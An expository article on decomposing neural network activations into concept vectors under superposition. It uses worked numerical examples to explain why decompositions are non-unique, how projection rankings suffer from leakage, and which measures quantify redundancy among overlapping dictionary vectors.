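# Decomposing neural activations into distinct concepts when concept vectors overlap

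## What does it mean to decompose an activation into concepts?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. At each layer, the network computes an activation for each position of the input, which is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers. A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers try to decompose the activation by rewriting the whole vector as a short list of concepts and their amounts, such as "a lot of *dog*, a little *rain*".

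In a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, the text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. By the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix can turn the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the prediction of the next token. The vector's individual coordinates have no special role, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights would leave the model's behavior unchanged. If the vector contains concepts, we have to look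 for them in directions other than the coordinate axes.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the assumption behind most of this work. Each concept, or "feature", has its own direction in activation space, and when several concepts are active, the activation is the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. Only this weighted sum has to be linear, so the model may still use a very nonlinear computation to work out from the text whether, for example, a dog is present.

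A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares thousands of dimensions per layer with millions of concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit the extra concepts in by using directions that are only close to perpendicular. Two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product (multiply them entry by entry and add up) is zero. The number of length-1 vectors that keep all their inner products below a small fixed bound can grow exponentially with the dimension. Using such directions causes interference, which means that an active concept also registers faintly along every direction that overlaps its own. A network can tolerate this if concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few of the many possible ones are active on any one input.

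Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each concept was inactive 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it represented all five, with vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

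This directly demonstrates superposition in toy networks, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) concludes from it that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations. The evidence for large language models is less direct, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says that superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

### The equation

The hypothesis fits on one line:

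x = Da + e

Here x is the activation, a column of *d* numbers. D is the dictionary, a table with *d* rows and *n* columns, where each column is a concept vector scaled to length 1. The list a holds *n* coefficients, one per concept, and nearly all of them are zero. A concept is active if its coefficient is nonzero, and the coefficient gives its strength. The remainder, e, is the part of the activation that the active concepts don't explain. (Many papers call it the residual, but it is unrelated to the residual stream.) A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more concept vectors than the activation has dimensions (*n* > *d*).

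Authors differ over what else to require. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) states the hypothesis with three conditions: *n* is far larger than *d*, the inner product of any two concept vectors is at most some small bound in absolute value, and at most *k* coefficients are nonzero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) requires the sum only to approximate the activation, but also requires that no coefficient be negative.

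The remainder can be large, and it can contain concepts missing from the dictionary or structure that doesn't suit the format. For example, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models that place the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which a single direction with a strength attached doesn't describe well. Researchers still disagree about whether such a circle is one concept or several correlated ones squeezed together.

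### Where the concept vectors come from

The equation takes D as given. In a trained network nobody knows it, and researchers have three main ways of supplying one.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a dictionary from unlabelled activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies those coefficients by D and adds a constant offset to rebuild the activation. Both are trained on a large collection of activations to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt vectors, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of nonzero coefficients low. The columns of the trained decoder are the concept vectors. They have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. The researcher chooses the number of columns before training. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million vectors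 for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 12 million of the latter in use. They caution that these sizes are not counts of the model's concepts.

J-lens vectors start from the model's vocabulary, so each comes with a name. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced them, use the Jacobian, a matrix that describes to first order how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and position alters the final-layer vector at that position and every later one. Each entry is the amount one output number moves per unit change in one input number. They average this matrix over positions and a thousand prompts to remove what is specific to any one context, then multiply the unembedding matrix by the result. Each row of the product is one token's J-lens vector at that layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes this vector as v = Jᵀu, where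 J is the averaged Jacobian and u is the token's own readout vector, and shows that v is the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest on average. Because each vector belongs to a single token, a word made of several tokens has no vector of its own. In a transcript about blackmail, for example, the lens turned up only the fragment *black*.

Labelled examples can give vectors only for concepts that someone has already named. The simplest method is to subtract averages. Gurnee and colleagues give the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", record the residual stream just before the reply begins, and subtract the mean of the same recording over 100 other concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary of this type, which Makelov and colleagues built for GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to finish a sentence with the right person's name. For each value of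 each relevant attribute, Makelov and colleagues took the mean activation over examples with that value and subtracted the overall mean. Adding one of these offsets per attribute to the overall mean reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve the model's behaviour on the task. Subtracting averages misses any property that leaves the average activation unchanged.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that supervised and SAE dictionaries both represent activations as nonnegative sums of directions and differ in how the directions are chosen. Directions from different dictionaries are still not interchangeable. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated their "Tell me about" vectors by sums of up to 16 J-lens vectors, the sums captured a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. A decomposition always depends on the dictionary,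 which has to be chosen before any question about the coefficients can be answered.

### Why one activation has many decompositions

Even with the dictionary settled, the coefficients are not. An invented example in three dimensions is enough to show this. The dictionary has four concept vectors, each of length 1:

- dog = (1, 0, 0)
- puppy = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- hound = (0.6, −0.8, 0)
- rain = (0, 0, 1)

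Suppose the activation is x = (3, 0, 1). One decomposition is 3 dog + 1 rain, which gives (3, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1). Another is 2.4 puppy + 1.8 hound + 1 rain, which gives (1.92, 1.44, 0) + (1.08, −1.44, 0) + (0, 0, 1). Both leave a remainder of zero. We can't tell from x alone whether earlier layers added dog or added puppy and hound, because the three numbers in x are the same either way.

The two answers exist because dog = 0.8 puppy + 0.6 hound. We can replace any amount *t* of dog with 0.8*t* of puppy and 0.6*t* of hound without changing the sum, so every value of *t* gives another exact decomposition.

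| Dog exchanged (*t*) | dog | puppy | hound | rain | Vectors used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1 | 4 |

The same thing happens in every overcomplete dictionary. With more vectors than dimensions, some combination of them with nonzero coefficients must add up to zero, and adding any multiple of that combination to a solution gives another solution. If the vectors span the space, there are *n* − *d* independent combinations of this kind, which means one in this example and millions in the largest SAE dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues note that J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so there is "no unique way to decompose" an activation into them. Overlap alone does not make the solution non-unique. If hound is removed from the example, dog still overlaps heavily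 with puppy, but 3 dog + 1 rain becomes the only exact solution.

To choose among the answers, researchers add conditions that are not in the equation. One is nonnegativity, which requires every coefficient to be zero or more. A concept can be absent or present to some degree, but it is hard to say what *minus 0.8 puppy* would mean in a list of active concepts. In the example, nonnegativity rules out the last row of the table and every other exchange with *t* below 0 or above 3, but a continuous range of answers remains. Researchers who also prefer few nonzero coefficients, a condition called sparsity, would choose 3 dog + 1 rain, the only exact decomposition that uses just two vectors.

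Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which both conditions are needed. They represent red, green and blue as three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which add up to zero. A dark red (one third of red and nothing else) then lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two colours are allowed and no amount can be negative, every point has only one decomposition. If negative amounts are allowed, the decomposition is ambiguous even with two colours, since one third of red equals minus one third of green plus minus one third of blue. However, salmon and white contain all three colours, so a decomposition limited to two colours cannot represent them, and it gives dark red for the salmon.

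Assuming sparsity is thus a claim about the network as well as a way to choose between reconstructions that fit equally well. If a model has only a few concepts active at once, and the dictionary contains them, the shortest list has a good chance of being the right one. If many are active, they can interfere, as Elhage and colleagues warn, so that several reconstructions fit the same activation. How short to make the list is partly a matter of judgement. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be written as a sum of at most *k* J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. They usually keep *k* at 25 or below, based on how many vectors seemed meaningfully active at a time, and call this choice "somewhat arbitrary".

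There are two common ways to make the list. Top-k projection takes the inner product of the activation with each concept vector separately and lists the *k* vectors with the largest inner products. A joint sparse fit chooses a few concept vectors and their coefficients together, so that their weighted sum is close to the activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, reports both when interpreting directions in terms of J-lens vectors. The two lists can differ, and Gurnee and colleagues find that the one from the joint fit is typically less redundant.

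## What does ranking concepts by projection measure?

Top-k projection begins with a projection score for each concept vector, which is its inner product with the activation. The full column of scores is s = Dᵀx, where Dᵀ is the dictionary with its rows and columns swapped. Replacing x with Da + e gives

s = DᵀDa + Dᵀe = Ga + Dᵀe

The Gram matrix G = DᵀD is the table of inner products between all pairs of concept vectors. Its diagonal entries are 1 because every vector has length 1. For a single concept *i*, with vector dᵢ, the equation becomes

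sᵢ = aᵢ + (sum of Gᵢⱼaⱼ over all other concepts *j*) + dᵢᵀe

The term aᵢ is the concept's own coefficient, the quantity we want. The sum is leakage from the other active concepts, each of which adds its strength times its overlap with concept *i*. The term dᵢᵀe is the part of the remainder that lies along dᵢ. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula without a remainder and calls the leakage interference. Statisticians call the method marginal regression. *Revisiting Marginal Regression* (Genovese, Jin and Wasserman, 2009) describes it as relating the outcome to each candidate variable separately and keeping the variables whose scores pass a cutoff.

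In the dog example, x = 3 dog + 1 rain. Dog has an inner product of 0.8 with puppy and 0.6 with hound, and rain is perpendicular to all three.

| Concept | Own coefficient | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| puppy | 0 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| hound | 0 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| rain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top three are all dog words, and rain, the only other concept in the activation, comes last. The scores also make poor coefficients. Using them this way gives 3 dog + 2.4 puppy + 1.8 hound + 1 rain = (6, 0, 1), which contains twice as much dog as the activation.

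Even the top-ranked concept may be inactive. If earlier layers had built the same x from 2.4 puppy, 1.8 hound and 1 rain, dog would still rank first. Its score would be 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 3, all of it leakage from puppy and hound.

Leakage can also hide an active concept. Suppose two active concepts have an inner product of −0.5 and strengths of 1 and 2. The weaker one then scores 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Genovese and colleagues prove that unless the active vectors are all perpendicular, some choice of coefficients, none of them close to zero, gives an active variable a score of exactly zero. Their coefficients can have either sign; if all are positive, cancellation requires at least one negative inner product. They also warn against overstating the theorem's importance, because we can inspect the scores, and if none is zero, exact cancellation has not happened. Partial cancellation is harder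 to rule out, since a low score could mean either that the concept is weak or that other concepts are lowering its score.

### Leakage between nearly perpendicular vectors

An overlap of 0.8 is large. The problem shrinks in a dictionary whose vectors are all close to perpendicular, but it doesn't disappear, because many small overlaps add up.

Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions, as in the residual stream of the language model Llama 3 8B, and 100 concepts are active, each with strength 1. If all concept vectors have unit length and point in independent random directions, the inner product of two such vectors is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. A typical pair is therefore about 89 degrees apart. But the activation's projection onto an inactive concept's vector includes leakage from all 100 active ones. The variances of these independent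 contributions add, so the total leakage has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) = 10/64, or about 0.16.

To appear on the list, an active concept has to outscore the highest-scoring inactive vectors. The largest of *N* independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the mean. (*A Comparison of Hamming Errors of Representative Variable Selection Methods* (2022) uses the same scale to set the cutoff for marginal regression.) With 100,000 inactive vectors, this bound is 4.8 standard deviations, or a leakage of about 0.75. The actual average maximum is closer to 0.69.

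The active concepts score about 1, give or take 0.16 because of leakage from each other. Under these assumptions, a list of the top 100 would have only one or two wrong entries. The ranking does much worse on weak concepts. If we add one more concept with a strength of 0.5, about 70 inactive vectors typically score higher than it does.

The estimate also assumes no remainder. For random directions, the standard deviation of the leakage is the length of the whole activation, including any remainder, divided by √*d*. If the 100 concepts supplied only a tenth of the activation's squared length, and the rest pointed in a random direction, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.49 and the largest leakage to about 2.4, while an active concept's own contribution would still be 1. This case may be closer to practice for J-lens vectors, since Gurnee and colleagues find that a sparse sum of them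 never accounts for more than 10% of activation variance. But a real remainder has structure, so these figures only indicate how much it could matter.

The assumption of random directions is the least realistic one. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features overlap because there are too few dimensions to keep them separate, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related in the data. The calculation above covers only incidental interference. Whenever dog is active, it leaks 0.8 onto puppy, which is more than the largest leakage that the 100 random concepts are likely to produce together. Longer activation vectors would reduce the random leakage but not the leakage from dog to puppy.

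*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the average leakage onto a concept depends on both the inner products and how often the overlapping concepts are active. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define the effective interference between two concepts as the product of three numbers: their inner product, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If two concepts are never active together, their effective interference is zero, however much their vectors overlap.

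Effective interference is a sensible measure of how the parts of a reconstruction interact, but it doesn't tell us whether a ranked list is right. Suppose dog and puppy are never active together. Their effective interference is zero, but puppy still scores 2.4 whenever dog has strength 3. Overlap of this kind may be especially common. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes simultaneous interference, where two overlapping features are both present, from alternating interference, where one is present and looks like the other. Toy models seem to avoid overlaps that cause a lot of simultaneous interference but tolerate a lot of alternating interference. If large models do the same, they will tend to give overlapping vectors to concepts that rarely occur together, and a ranking will list the absent concept next to the present one.

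### What changes the order

So far every concept vector has had length 1. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) writes the inner product as the length of the concept vector times the length of the activation times the cosine of the angle between them. Within one activation, the activation's length multiplies every score equally, so only the cosines and the lengths of the concept vectors can affect the order. If the hound vector were twice as long, its score would be 3.6 and it would rank above dog, even though its direction had not changed. Ranking by cosine removes this effect. When all concept vectors have length 1, as in the example, cosine and inner product give the same order, and the cosines here are 0.95, 0.76, 0.57 and 0.32.

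The vectors in many dictionaries have unequal lengths. The usual J-lens readout, for example, ranks tokens by inner products with J-lens vectors at their original lengths (apart from a normalisation factor that depends on the activation). Unequal lengths can even prevent a vector from ranking first for any activation. *Stolen Probability* (2020) shows that this happens to a word whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, meaning it is a weighted average of them. Its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed them all. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) concludes that trained models seldom have this problem. Scaling all vectors to length 1 prevents it, because each vector then has the highest score on an activation that points in the same direction.

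A vector's length may still be useful to the researcher. Moving the activation a given distance along a longer J-lens vector raises the token's score by more, on average. This is a reason to keep the original lengths when asking which words the activation promotes. The cosine is the appropriate measure for finding which directions the activation most resembles.

Subtracting the mean activation, or centring, often changes the order more, because activations tend to share a large common component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, the distance from the overall mean to a token type's average position is only about 0.8 times the length of that mean in the early and middle layers, and about 0.3 times at the last layer. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026)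 reports an average cosine of 0.75 between two random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a multimodal model. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations from the small language model Pythia-160m into clusters and found that centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002.

If m is the mean activation, each score splits into dᵢᵀm + dᵢᵀ(x − m). The term dᵢᵀm is the same for every input, so a concept vector that points along the mean gets a boost on every input. Suppose our activation comes from a collection of texts about dogs, with a mean of (2.5, 0, 0). Centring, which subtracts this mean, leaves (0.5, 0, 1), and the scores become 1 for rain, 0.5 for dog, 0.4 for puppy and 0.3 for hound. Rain now comes first because the scores measure how the activation differs from the average rather than what it contains. Leakage remains, since puppy still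 gets 0.8 times dog's score. Centring also makes negative scores harder to interpret. An activation with 1 dog in it would score −1.5 for dog, which means that it contains less dog than usual, not that dog is absent.

The result then depends on which inputs went into the mean. The study of text and image activations subtracts the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean, so the number of samples of each type doesn't shift the centre. It also scales every activation to length 1 before centring, because in one model, Emu3.5, text activations were about 19 times as long as image activations per token and would have dominated the comparison.

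Concept vectors can have a common component too. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds an average cosine of 0.518 between a model's unembedding vectors and their mean. It also compares each unembedding vector's inner product with one fixed vector before and after scaling the unembedding vectors to length 1. The two sets of inner products were almost uncorrelated, so scaling alone changed the ranking. When the mean unembedding vector was subtracted first, the two sets were strongly correlated.

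Centring doesn't always get rid of words that turn up everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens, a variant of their lens for words made of several tokens. They centred its vectors and whitened them (rescaled them to even out the directions in which activations vary most), but a few words still ranked near the top on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. The researchers removed these words from the vocabulary, which worked well but, as they admit, is not a principled solution.

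The last choice is where to cut the list. Top-k projection always returns *k* concepts, even if only one is active or none is. A threshold lets the number of concepts vary, and *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010) derives one for this kind of ranking that doesn't require knowing the number of active vectors in advance. In the random-direction example without a remainder, a threshold of 0.75 would admit an inactive vector in fewer than one activation in ten, but would miss about five of the 100 active concepts. A threshold on inner products doesn't carry over between layers if activations grow, and in GPT-2 the length of the mean activation grows from 35 to 379. A threshold on cosines removes the effect of length. Neither kind of threshold changes the order of the concepts, so in the dog example, any list long enough to include rain also includes puppy and hound.

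### When to use a ranked list

Ranking concepts by projection takes little compute. Genovese and colleagues give the amount of computation as the number of dimensions times the number of candidate vectors. For 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is about half a billion multiplications, or roughly a fifteenth of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. A researcher can therefore run the ranking on every token of a large set of transcripts. The ranking is also deterministic. It requires no choice of starting point or stopping rule, and two people with the same vectors and the same activation will get the same scores.

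A concept's score also doesn't depend on what else is in the dictionary. If we remove dog from the example, the only exact decomposition left is 2.4 puppy + 1.8 hound + 1 rain, so puppy's coefficient in a joint sparse fit jumps from 0 to 2.4. Its projection score stays at 2.4, though its rank rises from second to first. This makes results easier to compare between studies, since two dictionaries that share a vector will give it the same score. Projection is also less affected by near-duplicate concepts. Genovese and colleagues note that marginal regression tolerates strongly correlated variables better than the lasso, a standard method of joint fitting, because it doesn't have to divide a shared effect between them. In their simulations, which used regression problems rather than neural activations, the two methods performed comparably over a range of settings.

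The projection score is a natural way to measure whether one named concept is readable from the activation, because many parts of a network read their input by taking inner products. For example, Stevinson and colleagues point out that the final layer of a classifier scores each class by the inner product of the activation with that class's vector. Contributions from other concepts that overlap with the vector therefore count toward the class score. Similarly, if a later component reads along the puppy direction, it receives 2.4 whether or not an earlier layer wrote *puppy*, so 2.4 is the right number for predicting what that component will do, rather than the sparse coefficient of 0. Gurnee and colleagues use the score or the cosine for a single J-lens vector to test whether a particular concept is present above a threshold, and use a joint fit when they need an inventory of active concepts.

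Redundancy can also help a human reader, because a single word is often ambiguous and its neighbours on the list can clarify its meaning. After a model had read only the word *shark*, the top of the J-lens list also contained *whale*, *fish* and *ocean*, which makes the topic clear. But the list alone isn't enough evidence to count these as separate concepts, because each could be active in its own right or could rank high because its vector overlaps with the one for *shark*.

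## How is redundancy among concept vectors measured?

Researchers use "redundancy" for at least three different things. The whole dictionary may contain many overlapping vectors. The few vectors that a method reports for one activation, called the active set, may overlap with each other. Or two concepts may tend to be active on the same inputs, which is called co-firing. We can calculate both kinds of overlap from the concept vectors alone, but co-firing depends on the data. Concepts can therefore overlap without co-firing, as *dog* and *puppy* might if their vectors were similar but every text mentioned only one of the two. They can also co-fire without overlapping, since most texts about leashes could mention dogs even if the vectors for *dog* and *leash* were perpendicular.

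### Overlap across a whole dictionary

The most common measure is coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different concept vectors in the dictionary. In the dictionary of dog, puppy, hound and rain, the coherence is 0.8, the absolute inner product between dog and puppy.

An overcomplete dictionary can't have a coherence of zero. The Welch bound gives a minimum for *n* vectors in *d* dimensions:

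coherence ≥ √((*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1)))

For four vectors in three dimensions, the bound is 1/3, and vectors pointing from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners reach it. For 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015.

Random directions typically overlap by 0.016, which is close to this bound, but the largest overlap among the 5 billion pairs formed by the 100,000 vectors is about 0.10, far above it. Coherence measures only this largest overlap, so adding a near copy of one vector raises it from 0.10 to almost 1, even though the other vectors are no closer together. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) warns that one large inner product can make the score misleadingly high, and *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) calls coherence a "blunt instrument". Coherence remains popular partly because it is used in theorems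 about when a joint sparse fit finds the right concepts.

Averages describe the typical case better, but the result depends on what we average. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the mean squared inner product over all pairs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead takes each vector's largest absolute cosine with any other vector, then averages these maxima. In our example, the maxima are 0.8 for dog and puppy, 0.6 for hound and 0 for rain, which average 0.55. For 100,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the same average would be about 0.07.

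The two averages can respond very differently to duplicates. If every vector in the large random dictionary had one exact duplicate, the average of the maxima would rise from 0.07 to 1, but the mean squared inner product would rise by only 4%, because only one of each vector's 99,999 comparisons is with its duplicate. Checking each vector's nearest neighbour is therefore better for finding near-duplicates, while the mean over all pairs is more useful for estimating the leakage from randomly chosen concepts.

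Leakage usually comes from several concepts at once. The Babel function, or cumulative coherence, measures this as the largest sum of absolute inner products between one vector and any *r* others. For *r* = 1 it equals the coherence. In the example, it rises from 0.8 for *r* = 1 to 1.4 for *r* = 2, because dog overlaps with both puppy and hound. If *r* concepts are active with strength 1, no inactive concept can receive more leakage than this value. This bound is still a worst case. For the random dictionary and *r* = 100, it is a little under 6, while 100 randomly chosen active concepts typically leak only about 0.16 onto an inactive one.

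The function only roughly measures how well *r* vectors can approximate another one, which is how Costa and colleagues interpret it. If the dictionary contained a second copy of puppy under another name, dog's overlaps with the two copies would add up to 1.6, more than its 1.4 with puppy and hound. But the two copies would account for only 64% of dog's squared length, while puppy and hound together reproduce dog exactly.

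The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its concept vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with nonzero coefficients adds up to zero. The example has a spark of 3 because dog − 0.8 puppy − 0.6 hound = 0. If the spark is more than 2*k*, no activation has two different exact decompositions with at most *k* concepts each, since subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* vectors that adds up to zero.

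However, nobody knows a fast general way to compute the spark of a large dictionary. The spark also doesn't show when vectors are almost linearly dependent. Moving the hound vector toward rain by a thousandth of its length would raise the spark from 3 to 4, the maximum in three dimensions, but dog would still almost equal the same mixture of puppy and hound.

### Overlap within an active set

A dictionary with many overlapping vectors can still produce a list without redundancy if the method picks vectors that are far apart. To check a particular list, we compute the Gram matrix of only the vectors on it. The simplest summary is the mean cosine over all pairs, which is 0.8 for {dog, puppy} and 0 for {dog, rain}.

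Each eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is the sum of the vectors' squared components along one of a set of perpendicular axes. For *k* vectors of length 1, the *k* eigenvalues add up to *k*. They are all 1 if the vectors are perpendicular, and at least one is 0 if the vectors are linearly dependent.

For {dog, puppy} the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The larger one corresponds to the sum of the two vectors and the smaller one to their difference. Adding one unit of each concept moves the activation by a squared distance of 3.6, but exchanging a unit of dog for a unit of puppy moves it by only 0.4. A small error in the activation can therefore make it hard to tell which of the two is active. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, here 9, is the condition number.

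Two other measures turn the eigenvalues into something like a count of independent directions. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. For {dog, puppy}, it is 2²/(1.8² + 0.2²) = 1.22. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, after each is divided by their sum. For {dog, puppy}, this division gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the effective rank is 1.38. Both measures equal *k* if all *k* vectors are perpendicular to each other, and 1 if they all point the same way.

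The variance inflation factor measures how redundant a single vector is with the others. It equals 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the vector's squared length that the best weighted sum of the others accounts for. Puppy accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of dog's squared length, so dog's factor is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The name comes from regression. If the activation contains random noise, the variance of dog's fitted coefficient is about 2.8 times what it would be if the vectors were perpendicular.

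| Active set | Mean cosine | Gram eigenvalues | Condition number | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {dog, rain} | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {puppy, hound} | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {dog, puppy} | 0.8 | 1.8, 0.2 | 9 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 2.8 |
| {dog, puppy, hound} | 0.47 | 2, 1, 0 | infinite | 1.8 | 1.89 | infinite |

The last set is the only one in the table in which a combination of the other vectors can exactly replace one of them, yet mean cosine rates it as less redundant than {dog, puppy}. Puppy and hound are perpendicular, and neither comes close to reproducing dog on its own, so we can detect the redundancy only by considering all three vectors together.

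In larger sets, a vector can be exactly redundant even when all the cosines are small. For example, if we add to 25 perpendicular unit vectors their sum, scaled to length 1, the new vector has a cosine of only 0.2 with each of the others. The mean cosine over all pairs of the 26 vectors is 0.015, about the size of a typical overlap between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Yet the new vector is an exact linear combination of the other 25. The participation ratio is 24.1 and the effective rank is 24.7, so neither clearly shows the redundancy. It does show in the variance inflation factors, which are infinite, and in the smallest eigenvalue, which is zero.

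The participation ratio misses the problem because, for a given number of vectors, it depends only on their mean squared cosine. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the cosine matrix equals the sum of its squared entries, so the participation ratio for *k* vectors is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*m*), where *m* is the mean squared cosine over all pairs. The red, green and blue vectors that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane have cosines of −0.5 and a participation ratio of 2. Three vectors in space that are 60 degrees apart from one another have cosines of 0.5 and the same participation ratio. The three colour vectors add up to zero, so their variance inflation is infinite, but for the other three vectors it is only 1.5.

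The Welch bound follows from the same formula. A participation ratio can't exceed the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and vectors in *d* dimensions have at most *d* of these. When we apply the formula to all *n* vectors of a dictionary, the result is therefore at most *d*, so the mean squared cosine must be at least (*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1)). The largest squared cosine can't be smaller than the mean, so taking the square root gives the bound.

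The smallest eigenvalue and the variance inflation factors are the safest checks for an active set, while a participation ratio summarizes pairwise overlap. For a whole dictionary, Valentin and colleagues suggest the restricted isometry property as a more nuanced alternative to coherence. This property requires the Gram eigenvalues of every possible active set up to a given size to stay close to 1. A dictionary of 100,000 vectors has far too many such sets to check individually.

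Variance inflation factors also can't measure redundancy across a whole overcomplete dictionary, because the other vectors usually span the entire space and so reproduce any given vector exactly, which makes every factor infinite. It is more useful to test whether a few other vectors can approximate it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. They found that the vectors of an SAE often decompose into combinations of vectors from a smaller SAE, and that these combinations are often interpretable. So redundancy among several vectors also occurs in trained dictionaries.

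All of these numbers except the spark depend on how we define the inner product. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one that gives less weight to directions in which the dictionary vectors have a large total squared length. In our example, it halves the weight of the first coordinate, which dog, puppy and hound share. The cosine between dog and puppy then falls from 0.8 to 0.69, but puppy and hound, which were perpendicular, now have a cosine of −0.32. The spark stays the same because changing the inner product can't remove a linear dependence, so dog is still 0.8 puppy + 0.6 hound.

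### How much one concept adds to the fit

The measures so far are the same for every activation with the same active set. A concept's marginal gain shows how much it matters for a particular activation. It is the increase in squared error when we drop the concept and refit the other coefficients.

Suppose x = 2 dog + 1 puppy + 1 rain = (2.8, 0.6, 1). If we drop rain, no other vector can replace it, so the squared error rises from 0 to 1. If we drop puppy, the best fit raises dog's coefficient from 2 to 2.8 and misses only the 0.6 in the second coordinate, so the squared error is 0.36. Puppy and rain have the same coefficient, but the fit depends much less on puppy because dog can replace most of it. Dropping dog gives a squared error of 1.44.

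| Concept | Coefficient | Projection score | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2.8 | 1.44 |
| puppy | 1 | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Puppy ranks far above rain by projection but last by marginal gain. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the marginal gain is the squared coefficient divided by the variance inflation factor, which for puppy is 1²/2.78 = 0.36. If the coefficients can't be negative, the refit is more constrained and the gain can be larger.

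A concept can be present even if its marginal gain is low. Suppose the reported decomposition is 2 dog + 0.8 puppy + 0.6 hound + 1 rain, which is another way of writing 3 dog + 1 rain. We can drop any one of the three dog words because the other two can make up for it. Each therefore has a marginal gain of zero, but dropping all three raises the squared error by 9. So when vectors overlap, we can't treat marginal gains as shares of the explained activation, and we should remove redundant concepts one at a time, recalculating the gains after each removal. Gurnee and colleagues use the reverse quantity, the gain from adding one more vector, to define occupancy, their count of active J-lens vectors.

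### How often concepts are active together

The simplest measure of co-firing is the fraction of inputs on which a method reports both concepts, compared with the fraction expected by chance. If two unrelated concepts are each active on 10% of inputs, they should co-fire on about 1%. Co-firing on 8% would be strong evidence that the concepts are connected, whatever the angle between their vectors.

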